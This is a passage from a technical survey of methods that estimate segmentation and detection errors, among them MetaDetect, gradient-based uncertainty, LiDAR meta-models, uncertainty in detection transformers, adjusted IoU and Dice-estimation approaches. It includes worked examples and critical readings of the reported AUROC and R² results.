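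Schubert and colleagues also tried linear models and small neural networks, but gradient boosting did best on every dataset. As with segments, this may be because it can combine features. Four candidates, for example, may be few for a lorry that fills half the image but many for a distant car. The number of candidates also depends on the detector's settings, because MetaDetect counts only those above the score threshold. With a threshold of 0.4, box A would keep two of its displaced candidates and box B would have none.

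On the KITTI driving images, with a threshold of 0.01, a box's true IoU had a correlation of 0.71 with the number of candidates, 0.82 with the score, and 0.84 with the standard deviation of the scores within the group, which was the strongest single feature. Boxes with more varied scores in their group tended to have a higher IoU, probably because a clear object produces one box with a very high score and many weaker neighbours, while the scores around a spurious box are all low and therefore close together. If so, the standard deviation mostly repeats the information in the score.

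### How much MetaDetect improves on the score

Schubert and colleagues compared MetaDetect with a meta-model that uses only the score. They tested two detectors, YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, and repeatedly split the data into halves for training and testing the meta-model.

| Detector and images | Score threshold | AUROC, score alone | AUROC, MetaDetect |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, COCO | 0.5 | 80.6% | 89.8% |
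| YOLOv3, COCO | 0.1 | 91.3% | 95.1% |
| YOLOv3, KITTI | 0.5 | 91.8% | 96.4% |
| YOLOv3, KITTI | 0.1 | 96.0% | 97.2% |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 0.5 | 84.8% | 86.1% |
| Faster R-CNN, KITTI | 10⁻¹² | 99.82% | 99.93% |

In the first row, the share of wrongly ordered pairs of true and false boxes dropped from 19.4% to 10.2%. This was the largest drop among 18 combinations of detector, dataset and threshold, and the average was 2.3 points. With Faster R-CNN on the same images and threshold, the drop was only 1.3 points.

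At a threshold of 0.5, all remaining boxes have fairly high scores, so the score does little to distinguish them and other features can help more. A lower threshold makes both methods look better, as it did with R² in the earlier KITTI example.

The highest value in the study, 99.93%, is an extreme case of this and means very little. At a threshold of 10⁻¹², Faster R-CNN outputs boxes with scores so low that they are almost certainly wrong, and the score alone separates these from the correct ones with an AUROC of 99.82%. Schubert and colleagues also tested the detector on all the labelled KITTI images, presumably including those it was trained on, and they suspect that it had overfitted them. A value measured on training images doesn't show how well the method would find errors on new roads.

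The other AUROC values may also be somewhat too high. Schubert and colleagues balanced true and false boxes with SMOTE, which creates artificial examples of the rarer kind by interpolating between real ones. They don't say whether they did this before splitting the data. If they did, some test examples were mixtures of boxes from the training half, which would favour a flexible model with many features over one that has only the score.

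Monte Carlo dropout brought no measurable improvement. Schubert and colleagues inserted a dropout layer before the last layer of each of YOLOv3's three output branches and retrained the detector. They ran it ten times per image with half of each dropout layer's inputs switched off, and derived 20 more features from how the coordinates and score varied. Across nine settings, the AUROC never rose by more than 0.01 points. The outputs varied little between runs despite the high dropout rate, and Schubert and colleagues suggest that additional dropout layers might produce more useful variation.

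### Gradients from the detector's own predictions

The features so far come from the detector's output. Riedlinger, Rottmann and colleagues added evidence from the network's weights. In training, a loss function measures how far a prediction is from the annotation, and the gradient of the loss gives the change in each weight that would reduce it. In the first version of their paper, from 2021, they observed that training usually changes the weights only a little when a prediction is correct and a lot when it is badly wrong. A large gradient would therefore suggest an error, but computing it requires the annotation. They instead use the prediction itself as the annotation and calculate how strongly training on it would change the weights.

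A simple classifier shows why the result isn't zero. Suppose it gives three classes probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04. When this prediction is turned into an annotation, the values become 1, 0 and 0. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient at the output is the probabilities minus these values, (−0.10, 0.06, 0.04), and its length is 0.12. For probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, the gradient is (−0.50, 0.40, 0.10), and its length is 0.65. At the output, then, the gradient is just another dispersion measure. But the gradient for a weight in the last layer is this difference multiplied by the weight's input, so it also depends on the network's internal features.

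If the classifier gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.99, the gradient is tiny and doesn't flag the error. Riedlinger and colleagues show that wrong predictions have larger gradients on average exactly when gradient size is positively correlated with the error rate. The method therefore depends on the network being less certain where it makes more errors.

Applying this to a single box takes two further steps. A detector's loss covers all its output boxes at once. If the annotation contained only the box in question, every other correct detection in the image would count as an error and dominate the gradient. Comparing the box only with itself doesn't work either, because the location error would then be zero. Riedlinger and colleagues therefore compare the box with its group of candidates, much as MetaDetect does:

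$$g_j = \nabla_w \, \mathcal{L}\big(\mathrm{cand}[\hat{y}_j],\ \bar{y}_j\big)$$

Here $w$ stands for the weights, $\hat{y}_j$ for the box and $\bar{y}_j$ for the same box written as an annotation. The location part of this gradient tends to be large when the candidates lie far from the final box, so it partly reflects the disagreement that MetaDetect measures.

For YOLOv3, the method calculates six gradients, one for each of the location, score and class parts of the loss in each of the last two layers. It summarizes each gradient by its minimum, maximum, mean, standard deviation and two measures of its overall size. Gradient boosting then uses the resulting 36 numbers as features.

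### Comparison with dropout and ensembles

Riedlinger and colleagues compared the gradient features with MetaDetect, Monte Carlo dropout with 30 runs, and an ensemble of five separately trained copies of the detector. They trained a gradient boosting model on each set of features and never split one image's boxes between the training and test data. The AUROC values for YOLOv3 were as follows.

| Features | Pascal VOC | COCO | KITTI |
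|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 90.7% | 83.0% | 96.5% |
| Dropout | 96.7% | 89.0% | 97.6% |
| Ensemble | 96.9% | 89.0% | 98.0% |
| MetaDetect | 95.8% | 87.2% | 98.2% |
| Gradients | 95.8% | 88.1% | 98.0% |
| Dropout, ensemble and MetaDetect | 97.7% | 91.1% | 98.6% |
| All four | 98.0% | 91.7% | 98.7% |

All four methods clearly beat the score, and none was best everywhere. Their ranking also depends on the measure. On COCO, dropout and the ensemble had the highest AUROC, but MetaDetect and the gradients had a larger area under the precision-recall curve, at about 69.5% compared with 65% for dropout and 64% for the ensemble.

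Dropout was useful on its own in this experiment, although Schubert and colleagues had gained nothing by adding it to MetaDetect. The two results are compatible, since dropout may contain much the same information as the candidates. The number of runs is unlikely to explain the difference. The *Supplementary Material to Gradient-Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty for Deep Object Detectors* (2023) reports that the AUROC for dropout on KITTI was 97.4% with 10 runs and 97.6% with 30.

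Combining dropout, the ensemble and MetaDetect scored two points higher on COCO than the best single method, so these methods are not fully redundant. Adding the gradients gained another half point. This supports Riedlinger and colleagues' claim that gradients contain information the other features lack, but the gain is small for a system that already runs the other methods.

Results for other detectors on COCO varied much more:

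| Detector | Score | MetaDetect | Gradients | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 83.8% | 91.3% | 91.4% | 92.3% |
| RetinaNet | 85.0% | 85.1% | 85.6% | 87.2% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 94.1% | 94.1% | 94.0% | 94.8% |

MetaDetect improved Faster R-CNN by 7.5 points here, compared with 1.3 in the 2020 study. The two studies used different implementations and score thresholds, so the gain can vary even for the same detector. Cascade R-CNN, which refines each box in three stages, was the strongest detector of the group. Its own score was so good that neither set of features improved on it alone, and both together added only 0.7 points. The gains reported for YOLOv3 may therefore not carry over to strong modern detectors, and developers who use one should measure what a meta-model adds before installing it.

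Besides ranking boxes better, a meta-model can correct a detector's overconfidence. Riedlinger and colleagues sorted YOLOv3's boxes on Pascal VOC into ten groups by confidence and compared the average confidence in each group with the share of correct boxes. Weighted by group size, the average gap was 4.0 percentage points for YOLOv3's score, 0.3 for MetaDetect and 0.5 for the gradients. With all groups weighted equally, the gaps were 11.4, 1.2 and 2.0 points. The gap for the score is smaller by the first measure probably because most boxes have very low scores, where the score is nearly right. It was clearly overconfident among high-scoring boxes, which are the ones a driving system would act on.

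An average over all classes can also hide poor results for rare but important ones, so Riedlinger and colleagues separately examined the 1,152 pedestrians in their KITTI test images. At a threshold that lost about 100 pedestrians, the combination of all four methods left about 250 fewer false pedestrian boxes than the score did. MetaDetect or the gradients alone left close to 100 fewer. The advantage shrank at thresholds that lost more than 200 pedestrians.

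The methods differ greatly in how much they slow the detector. On one graphics card, plain YOLOv3 processed 43.5 KITTI images per second. This fell to 34.8 with gradients from the last layer, 31.5 with dropout, and 9.2 with the ensemble, whose five detectors ran one after another.

Gradients take fairly little computation because they need few operations per box. For example, suppose the last layer has 1,024 input channels, 255 output channels, filters one pixel wide and a grid of 13 × 13 positions. Ignoring constant factors, repeating this layer once for dropout takes 1,024 × 255 × 169 operations, or about 44 million, while the gradient for one box takes 255 × 169 + 1,024 × 255, or about 0.3 million. The gradients for 150 boxes, roughly the number per image in these tests, therefore take about as many operations as one dropout run. However, computing them adds a delay because it can only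 start once the detector has finished, and it would take longer for a crowded scene with more boxes.

### Boxes in laser scans

LiDAR detectors draw three-dimensional boxes around groups of measured points. Riedlinger, Schubert and colleagues (2023) adapted MetaDetect to these detectors in *LMD*. Their 90 features include the volume of a box, the number of laser points inside it, how strongly those points reflect the beam, and statistics on the displaced candidates. They count a box as a true positive if its IoU with a real object, seen from above, is at least 0.5, so a box with the right footprint but the wrong height can still count as a true positive.

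They compared three sets of inputs: the score alone, the box's own values (position, dimensions, orientation, class and score), and the full set of features. The data came from KITTI, the nuScenes driving recordings and a private collection by Aptiv, a supplier to the car industry.

| Detector and data | AUROC, score | AUROC, box's own values | AUROC, all 90 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars, KITTI | 95.3% | 95.4% | 95.9% |
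| CenterPoint, KITTI | 92.7% | 93.4% | 94.7% |
| PointPillars, nuScenes | 81.3% | 90.0% | 92.8% |
| CenterPoint, nuScenes | 86.2% | 95.3% | 96.3% |
| PointPillars, Aptiv | 85.6% | 92.7% | 94.0% |
| CenterPoint, Aptiv | 89.1% | 91.3% | 92.8% |

Most of the improvement on nuScenes came from the box's own values. Similarly, MetaSeg could recognise many false segments by size and shape alone. A meta-model can learn, for instance, that a pedestrian box three metres long is suspicious, or that the detector's score is less reliable far from the sensor. This only helps if the meta-model can combine features. Using the box's own values for CenterPoint on nuScenes, logistic regression reached 90.6% and gradient boosting 95.3%.

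For CenterPoint on nuScenes, adding the most helpful remaining feature at each step brought the meta-model's AUROC to within 0.2 points of its value with all 90 features after five steps. The calibration error was also eight percentage points lower than that of the detector's score. With all 90 features, the meta-model wrongly rejected 7,002 true boxes and accepted 4,484 false ones. Its accuracy was 93.0%, which implies a total of about 163,000 boxes. Some of the boxes labelled false probably contained real objects that the annotators had missed.

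The candidate count was more useful for some detectors than for others. On nuScenes, its correlation with a box's true IoU was 0.66 for PointPillars and 0.30 for CenterPoint. CenterPoint locates objects by their centres, which may leave fewer informative duplicates. Using all 90 features instead of just the box's own values gained 2.8 points for PointPillars and 1.0 for CenterPoint, which fits this explanation.

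### Detectors without non-maximum suppression

Duplicates mean something different in detection transformers such as DETR. These networks output a fixed number of predictions, typically several hundred, and do not need NMS. During training, an algorithm matches each annotated object with exactly one prediction and labels all the others as background. Park, Sobolewski and Azizan (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers*, worked out how this matching affects the confidence of the duplicates.

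Suppose training matches a certain prediction to an object with probability $P$, and otherwise labels it as background. Let $q$ be the probability that the network gives to there being an object in the box, and $w$ the reduced weight of background errors in the loss, typically 0.1. The part of the expected loss that depends on $q$ is

$$-P \log q - w(1-P)\log(1-q)$$

Setting its derivative to zero gives the best value for $q$:

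$$q^* = \frac{P}{P + w(1-P)}$$

If the network can identify in advance which prediction will be matched in training, $P$ is close to 1 for that prediction and close to 0 for the rest. The best confidence is then high for that prediction and near zero for its duplicates. If two predictions are equally likely to be matched, $P$ is 0.5 and $q^*$ is 0.91 for both. Even at $P$ = 0.1, $q^*$ is 0.53, because the loss gives background errors so little weight.

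Measurements on COCO agreed with this. Almost all unmatched predictions had confidence near zero, yet many of their boxes fitted real objects well. Park and colleagues explain that any duplicate might still be matched during training, and a badly placed box would then cause a large location error.

A meta-model for a detection transformer cannot simply reuse the patterns that MetaDetect found in YOLOv3's output. With NMS, several confident candidates in the same place are evidence for the final box, whereas confident duplicates from a detection transformer suggest that the network failed to converge on one prediction. Low confidence is also ambiguous, because the box may be a doubtful detection, such as a person on a billboard, or a suppressed duplicate of a pedestrian that the network has clearly detected with another box. Whether a more confident box covers the same place would probably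 be a useful feature, but Park and colleagues did not test a meta-model for single boxes.

Park and colleagues examined which predictions a user should keep. Common measures are poor guides to this choice. Average precision, the standard measure of detector performance, was best with almost no filtering, which leaves hundreds of boxes per image. Conventional calibration error was best with a confidence threshold near 1, because it doesn't count objects that lose all their boxes. The researchers propose an object-level calibration error instead. For each real object, it averages the class probabilities of all retained boxes that overlap the object sufficiently, then takes the squared difference between that average and the correct answer.

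For example, one box might give a pedestrian a probability of 0.90 for "person", while two suppressed duplicates give 0.02 each and no other object class has any probability. If the threshold keeps only the first box, the error is (1 − 0.90)² = 0.01. If it keeps all three, the average probability falls to 0.31 and the error rises to 0.47. If it removes all three, the error is 1. The best threshold by this measure was around 0.3 for most of the detection transformers tested, but about 0.5 for UP-DETR, so a threshold that works for one model may keep too many duplicates in another.

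Confident duplicates also indicate that a detector may have done poorly on the image as a whole. Park and colleagues took the average confidence of the retained boxes and subtracted a multiple of the average confidence of the rejected ones. On COCO, the result correlated with the detector's average precision on each image at 0.59 to 0.66, compared with 0.48 to 0.55 for the retained boxes alone. Crowded scenes may explain part of this, since they are harder and contain more objects that compete for the same predictions. On street scenes with artificial fog, which differ strongly from the training images, the correlation fell to between 0.28 and 0.35.

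## Estimating how good a segment, box or mask is

Meta-classification treats a good outline and a poor one alike if both count as true positives. Meta-regression instead uses the same features to estimate the amount of overlap. Its target for boxes is the ordinary IoU, but this measure is flawed for segments when the network predicts an object in several pieces.

### Adjusted IoU

Suppose an annotated object has 100 pixels, and the network predicts it as two pieces of 50 pixels, separated by a line thin enough to ignore. Together the pieces cover the object, but each has an IoU of only 0.5 because it covers half of it. Rottmann and colleagues show an example from a street scene, where a predicted traffic light cuts a small piece off a region of vegetation. The piece has a very low IoU even though its pixels are classified correctly.

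Their adjusted IoU leaves out the parts of the object that other predicted segments of the same class already cover:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{adj}(k) = \frac{|k \cap K'|}{|k \cup (K' \setminus Q)|}$$

Here $K'$ is the union of all annotated regions of the segment's class that segment $k$ touches, and $Q$ contains the pixels of all predicted segments of that class that touch $K'$. (The definition of $Q$ printed in the 2018 paper doesn't mention the class. Without that condition $Q$ would always cover the whole of $K'$, since every pixel belongs to some predicted segment, but the paper's later explanation includes it.)

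In the example, the two pieces together cover the whole object, so each has an adjusted IoU of 50/50 = 1. If the network had predicted only one piece, that piece's adjusted IoU would be 50/100 = 0.5. If the second piece covered only 30 of its 50 pixels, the 20 uncovered pixels would be included in the denominator for both pieces. The first would then have an adjusted IoU of 50/70 = 0.71 and the second 30/50 = 0.60.

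This target suits segments because the features describe one segment at a time. They can show that a segment has confident predictions in its interior and a clean outline, but not whether another segment covers the rest of the object. With the ordinary IoU, the meta-model has to predict something its inputs contain little information about.

The adjustment solves only part of this problem, because a small, correct segment can still get a low value when the network misses pixels elsewhere in the object. For example, a 50-pixel segment inside a 5,000-pixel person has an ordinary IoU of 0.01. Its adjusted IoU is 1 if a second segment covers the rest of the person, but only 50/200 = 0.25 if the second segment leaves 150 pixels uncovered. Rottmann and colleagues also considered the share of a segment's pixels that are correct, which would avoid this. They advise against using it alone because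 it gives a perfect value to any correct segment, even if the network missed the rest of the object.

The adjusted IoU is never lower than the ordinary IoU, and the two are zero in exactly the same cases, so choosing between them does not affect meta-classification under the zero-overlap rule. In meta-regression on Cityscapes, the adjusted version raised R² from 72.8% to 75.0% for the stronger network and from 79.6% to 81.5% for the weaker one.

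### What an estimate says about one segment

Rottmann and colleagues fitted a linear regression to the same segments and features they had used for meta-classification. The residual in the table is the standard deviation of the difference between estimated and true adjusted IoU.

| Test | R², mean entropy alone | R², all features | Residual, mean entropy alone | Residual, all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
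| Cityscapes, stronger network | 49.0% | 75.0% | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Cityscapes, weaker network | 49.1% | 81.5% | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Brain scans, 2D network | 77.3% | 84.2% | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Brain scans, 3D network | 72.9% | 79.6% | 0.20 | 0.17 |

An R² of 75% means that the meta-model only halves the typical error of always guessing the average IoU. R² compares squared errors, so the 25% that remains corresponds to a typical error √0.25 = 0.5 times as large. For the stronger network, the error falls from about 0.36, a value inferred from that network's figures, to 0.18.

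Suppose the meta-model estimates an IoU of 0.6 for a segment predicted by the stronger network. If the errors were normally distributed, the true value would lie between 0.42 and 0.78 about two-thirds of the time and fall below 0.5 nearly 30% of the time. The segment is probably neither excellent nor spurious, but the user can't tell whether it would pass a 0.5 threshold. The real errors can't be exactly normal, because a quarter of these segments have an IoU of exactly 0 and none can exceed 1. The residual is also an average over segments of all sizes, so it may not apply to the few large ones.

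Comparing two segments by their estimates works well if the estimates are far apart. Under the same assumption, and with independent errors, a segment with an estimate of 0.8 is actually better than one with an estimate of 0.4 in about 94% of cases. For estimates of 0.7 and 0.6, the share falls to 65%. The estimates are therefore good enough to sort segments roughly into good, mediocre and bad, for example to decide which ones an annotator should check first.

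The best results for street scenes come from the KITTI videos, where the meta-model could use a segment's features from earlier frames. In 2019, Rottmann and colleagues reported an R² of 87.0% for gradient boosting with five frames, with a residual of 0.11, but a small neural network reached 87.2% with a single frame. Their best result was 5.6 points higher than a linear model's with single frames, so nearly all of this gain came from the more flexible meta-models rather than from tracking segments across frames.

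They also trained gradient boosting only on substitute labels from the stronger segmentation network. R² was 86.9%, almost the same as with human annotation, but the AUROC for false positives fell by more than two points. One possible reason is that a small error in a substitute label changes the IoU only slightly but can turn a false positive into a true positive.

### Boxes and the score threshold

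For boxes, Schubert and colleagues trained gradient boosting on the MetaDetect features to predict the IoU. The results vary enormously with the score threshold.

| Detector and images | Score threshold | R², score alone | R², MetaDetect |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, KITTI | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| YOLOv3, KITTI | 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| YOLOv3, KITTI | 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| YOLOv3, COCO | 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
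| YOLOv3, COCO | 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Faster R-CNN, KITTI | 10⁻¹ | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Faster R-CNN, KITTI | 10⁻⁶ | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Faster R-CNN, KITTI | 10⁻¹² | 0.79 | 0.88 |

R² depends on how much IoU varies among the boxes, and a high threshold removes most of the clearly bad ones. This effect can be strong. Suppose, for example, that good boxes have an average IoU of 0.8 and bad ones 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.13 in each group, and that the meta-model's typical error is always 0.10.

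| Boxes above the threshold | Standard deviation of true IoU | Typical error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good boxes only | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| One bad box for each good one | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.93 |
| Nine bad boxes for each good one | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.84 |

The meta-model is equally accurate in all three rows. R² rises when bad boxes are added to the good ones, because the true values then vary more, and falls again when most boxes are bad. Faster R-CNN follows the same pattern, with R² values of 0.41, 0.92 and 0.88, although the detector may have been trained on these images.

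A driving system acts on the boxes that remain after thresholding, so the lower R² values are usually the relevant ones. With an R² of 0.45, the typical error is only about a quarter smaller than if one guessed the average IoU for every box. The features that MetaDetect adds to the score contribute less than they appear to in the table. On KITTI at a threshold of 0.5, MetaDetect gains three points over a simple linear regression on the score alone, which reached 0.42. The gain in the table is five points, partly because gradient boosting is a poor choice when the score is the only input. At a threshold of 0.1, linear regression and gradient boosting do equally well with the score alone, so MetaDetect's gain of six points is genuine.

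A paper that reports R² for boxes should therefore also report the residual, which depends much less on the mixture of boxes and shows users directly how far off a single estimate may be.

### Estimates for a whole mask

In medical imaging, the task is often to estimate how well one mask fits one organ or lesion. This requires only one quality value per image, usually the Dice coefficient, so researchers have tried methods that would be too slow or too coarse for a street scene with 90 segments.

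Reverse classification accuracy treats the predicted mask as if it were correct and trains a new, simple segmentation model on that one image. It then applies the new model to reference images that have expert masks. If the predicted mask outlines the liver properly, the new model should learn what a liver looks like and find it in at least some of the reference images. If the mask includes half of the stomach, the new model learns to label stomach as liver and does badly on all of them. The method uses the highest Dice on any reference image as its estimate of the predicted mask's quality, because a poor result on one reference may only mean that the two patients differ. With Dice values of 0.55, 0.81 and 0.74 on three references, the estimate would be 0.81.

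The approach needs no examples of bad masks. But, as *Cross-Model Agreement as a Deployment-Time Reliability Signal for Automatic Polyp Segmentation* points out, it requires training a model for every new image and depends on the choice of references. It probably also works better for organs, which have a similar shape and position in most people, than for tumours or polyps.

A learned Dice estimator is faster once trained. This network takes an image and a predicted mask and outputs a Dice value directly. Training it requires many masks of known and varied quality. Good segmentation networks produce few bad masks, so developers often create more by shifting, shrinking or tearing correct ones. An estimator trained this way may learn to recognise artificial damage better than real networks' mistakes.

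### Agreement between models

Another option is to run a second segmentation model on the same image and calculate the Dice score between the two masks. If one mask has 1,000 pixels, the other has 800, and they share 720, their agreement is 2 × 720/1,800 = 0.80. Low agreement means at least one mask is wrong, but the agreement isn't an estimate of the true Dice score, because both models can make the same mistake.

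The polyp study tested this on 1,223 colonoscopy images from four collections that neither model had seen in training. A mask counted as failed if its true Dice was below 0.50. The study tried four second models, called referees.

| Second model | AUROC, all images | AUROC without empty masks |
|---|---|---|
| SegFormer-B0, a different architecture | 0.960 | 0.876 |
| UNet++, a different architecture | 0.938 | not reported |
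| Same architecture, trained separately | 0.923 | 0.783 |
| MedSAM, guided by the first model's mask | 0.863 | not reported |

MedSAM has the most unusual architecture of the four but did worst. It needs a box around the object as a starting point, and this box came from the first model's mask. If the first model outlined a fold in the bowel wall, MedSAM was given a box around the same fold. Two models with the same architecture but separate training made a better pair, so independence between the models matters more than a difference in architecture.

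The last column of the table is more informative. The first model produced an empty mask for 177 images, all of them failures because every image contained a polyp. By the paper's counts, there were 236 failures in total, so a rule that flags empty masks would catch three-quarters of them without a second model. In a real examination, most frames contain no polyp, so an empty mask is usually right and this rule would be of little use.

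With the empty masks removed, agreement with SegFormer still scored 0.876. The baselines that used only one model did much worse, with the score for mask roundness falling from 0.927 to 0.709 and the score for a test based on altered copies of the image falling from 0.905 to 0.621. Agreement was therefore the strongest of the tested methods on non-empty masks, which are the cases that matter, although only 59 failures remained among them.

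Empty masks also explain most of the gain when a clinic rejects the cases with the lowest agreement. With the separately trained model of the same architecture, rejecting 20% of the images raised the average Dice of the rest from 0.731 to 0.861. But in 248 images, just over 20%, at least one of the two masks was empty, so the agreement was zero. Removing only the 177 images in which the first model's mask was empty would have raised the average to about 0.855. In the other 71, only the second model's mask was empty, and the first model's mask was satisfactory in about 83% of them. Comparing two non-empty masks helps when more images are rejected, and rejecting half of them raised the average to 0.911.

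*Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (Oliveira-Stahl, Schroder and colleagues, 2026) combines three existing programs that outline the hippocampus, a small brain structure whose volume doctors use to diagnose dementia. The programs are deliberately different. Two are neural networks, and the third compares the scan with annotated examples. The researchers averaged the programs' probabilities, calculated the entropy at every point in and immediately around the predicted region, and combined these values into one number per hippocampus.

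The researchers counted a mask as failed if its Dice was below 0.82. Entropy flagged 91.7% of the failures in their test data, but only 44.2% of the masks it flagged had failed. An expert using it would check about 35 of every 100 masks, instead of all 100, and find around 15 failures. The variance between the programs flagged 83% of the failures, and about 35% of the masks it flagged had failed. All these figures are uncertain because the study had expert outlines for only 59 patients, and the researchers set a separate flagging threshold for each of its three datasets.

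### From pixel confidence to one number

How a method combines pixel values matters as much for whole masks as for segments. Averaging uncertainty over the entire image is a particularly poor choice because it can rank a better mask below a worse one. Suppose two images are the same size, one predicted mask is 20 × 20 pixels and the other 100 × 100, and only the outermost ring of pixels in each mask is uncertain. The small mask has 76 uncertain pixels and the large one 396, so the average uncertainty is about five times as high for the image with the large mask. But if all these pixels turn out to be wrong, the large mask has a Dice of 0.98 and the small one only 0.90.

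Zenk and colleagues (2025) examined this step in *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation*, using five public collections of three-dimensional scans with realistic differences between training and test data. They found that how pixel confidences were combined had a large effect on the results. The best method overall trains several copies of a segmentation network and averages the Dice between all pairs of their masks (ten pairs for five copies), without using pixel confidences. Dice measures disagreement relative to the size of the object, so it avoids the problem in the example.

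The average pairwise Dice is therefore a sensible baseline for new estimators. It requires several network runs per image, which is usually acceptable for a scan that a doctor reads later but may be too slow during an operation.

### Ranking cases and ranking revisions

An estimator can be good at finding the worst masks in a collection and still fail to identify the better of two masks for the same patient. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found this in *Medical Image Segmentation Is Now Just Another Coding Task*, when they asked coding agents (language models that write and run programs) to segment medical images and then improve their results.

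The agents first wrote a segmentation program for each task, then looked at the program's masks one by one and revised them up to five times. When the researchers told them the true Dice after every revision, the average Dice rose from 0.659 to 0.790. When the agents could only look at pictures of their own masks, it rose to 0.689. They could produce better masks, but without the true Dice they couldn't tell which changes were improvements. They rated their revision as better in 91% of the cases they modified, but the Dice had increased in only 50%.

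Cao and colleagues then gave the agents 60 minutes to train their own Dice estimators on annotated images and artificially damaged masks. The estimates had a rank correlation with the true Dice of 0.66 to 0.88 across different cases, which would normally count as a success, but only 0.25 among revisions of the same case.

These two results are compatible because most of the variation in quality is between cases. In this invented example, an estimator correctly predicts how hard each scan is but, for every revision, predicts the wrong direction of change in quality.

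| Scan | True Dice of three revisions | Estimated Dice |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.90, 0.92, 0.94 | 0.93, 0.92, 0.91 |
| Medium | 0.70, 0.72, 0.74 | 0.73, 0.72, 0.71 |
| Hard | 0.40, 0.42, 0.44 | 0.43, 0.42, 0.41 |

The rank correlation between estimated and actual quality is 0.80 over all nine masks but −1 within each scan. Choosing the revision with the highest estimate would therefore always select the worst one for that scan, even though no estimate is off by more than 0.03.

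The agents' estimators barely helped in practice. In seven runs, the average final Dice was 0.709 with the estimator, 0.700 without it and 0.798 with the true Dice. Of 38 masks that initially failed, the agents rescued 11 with the estimator, 10 without it and 36 with the true Dice. Cao and colleagues explain that the estimators easily recognised artificial damage but not the small differences between real revisions.

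This was only an hour of training by an agent, and an estimator designed for the task might do better. But the result reveals a gap in the usual evaluation. The R² values for segments and boxes also come from comparisons across many different objects, so they show that meta-regression can direct an annotator to the worst predictions in a dataset, but not that it can choose between two boxes for the same car. Testing that separately would require several candidates per object.

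### A detector's accuracy on a new dataset

A developer who takes a detector to a new city also needs to know how well it performs there overall. The standard measure is mean average precision (mAP), which combines the rates of correct and missed detections and is usually averaged over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. Calculating mAP requires annotated images, but *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability* (Yoo, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate it from the boxes before and after NMS.

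Their first measure, consistency, compares each final box with the smallest box that encloses all of its overlapping candidates. Box A from the MetaDetect example is 100 pixels wide and 60 high, and its candidates are shifted 5 pixels to the left and 5 and 10 pixels to the right. The enclosing box is 115 pixels wide, so the IoU is 6,000/6,900 = 0.87. The method also measures how close the two boxes' centres are, as 1 minus their distance divided by half the final box's diagonal. The centres are 2.5 pixels apart and half the diagonal is 58.3 pixels, which gives 0.96. Consistency is the average of the two values, 0.91.

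For a whole image with $N$ final boxes, the measure is

$$S_C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\mathrm{IoU}_i + \mathrm{CC}_i}{2}\,\sigma_C(h_i)$$

where $\mathrm{CC}_i$ is the closeness of the centres and $h_i$ the score of the box. The weight $\sigma_C$ is almost 1 for a score of 0.4 and almost 0 for a score of 0.6, so only boxes with low scores count.

A high value predicts a low mAP, although in MetaDetect agreement among the candidates is usually evidence that a box is good. Yoo and colleagues suggest that when tightly clustered candidates all have low scores, the detector is repeatedly predicting boxes where there is no object. Some of these clusters may also be real objects that are hard to detect, which would also point to a low mAP.

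The second measure, reliability, is the share of all candidates that belong to final boxes with a score above 0.5. Candidates with very high scores count about five times as much as those with very low ones. A high value predicts a high mAP. The method averages both measures over the images and inserts them into a linear formula:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{mAP}} = w_0 + w_1 \bar{S}_C + w_2 \bar{S}_R$$

To find the three weights, Yoo and colleagues needed many datasets with known mAP. They took samples of 250 annotated images, of street scenes and other subjects, from several collections. They made 50 altered versions of each sample by applying ten kinds of damage, such as noise, fog and blur, at five levels of severity. They fitted the formula to all collections except one and estimated the mAP on the unaltered images of the remaining one.

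The new method's typical error, averaged over four detectors and two ways of altering the images, was 5.0 percentage points for cars and 3.6 for pedestrians. The best competing methods had errors of 6.9 and 6.0. One of them, which compares the boxes with and without dropout, has to run the detector twice, while the new method runs it once. The two measures, consistency and reliability, largely duplicate each other. For one detector, the error was 6.7 points with consistency alone, 6.5 with reliability alone and 6.4 with both.

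The training images also have to resemble the new ones in difficulty. When Yoo and colleagues fitted the formula only to mildly altered images, the error for that detector was 3.6 points. When they fitted it to the most severely altered images instead, the error was 12.3 points, probably because a formula learned from nearly unusable images does not apply to normal ones.

The mAP values in these experiments ranged from almost 0 to about 40%. With an error of five points, a developer can notice that a detector has lost half its accuracy in a new place, but still has to annotate some images to decide which of two similar detectors is better there.

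## Testing an error predictor: comparison scores, changed conditions and faulty labels

Most of the AUROC values so far come from favourable tests. Researchers compared a meta-model with a simple baseline, such as the detector's score, on images much like its training images, and treated every human annotation as correct. Someone who wants to use the meta-model also needs to know whether it is better than a filter the system already has and whether it still works in fog. Some of the "false positives" it failed to flag may be real objects that an annotator overlooked.

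### Keeping nine segments out of ten

In an October 2026 preprint, Kang and colleagues examined the choice of baseline and the effect of bad weather. They used three segmentation networks (SegFormer, DeepLabV3 and OCRNet), whose designs date from 2017 to 2021. The images were 500 scenes from Cityscapes and 806 from ACDC, a collection of street scenes in fog, rain and snow and at night. They trained the error predictors on 300 of the Cityscapes images and applied them unchanged to the other 200 and to two groups of ACDC images. For each of the 300 training images, they used a predictor trained without that image. This gave twelve comparisons, one for each network on each of the four groups of images.

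In each comparison, the researchers discard the 10% of segments in every image that a ranking rates most suspect. For an image with 118 segments, they discard 11. They then calculate the share of the remaining segments that are false positives under the zero-overlap rule, and average this share over the images. Because they discard the same number of segments per image for every ranking, no ranking can score better just by having more segments discarded.

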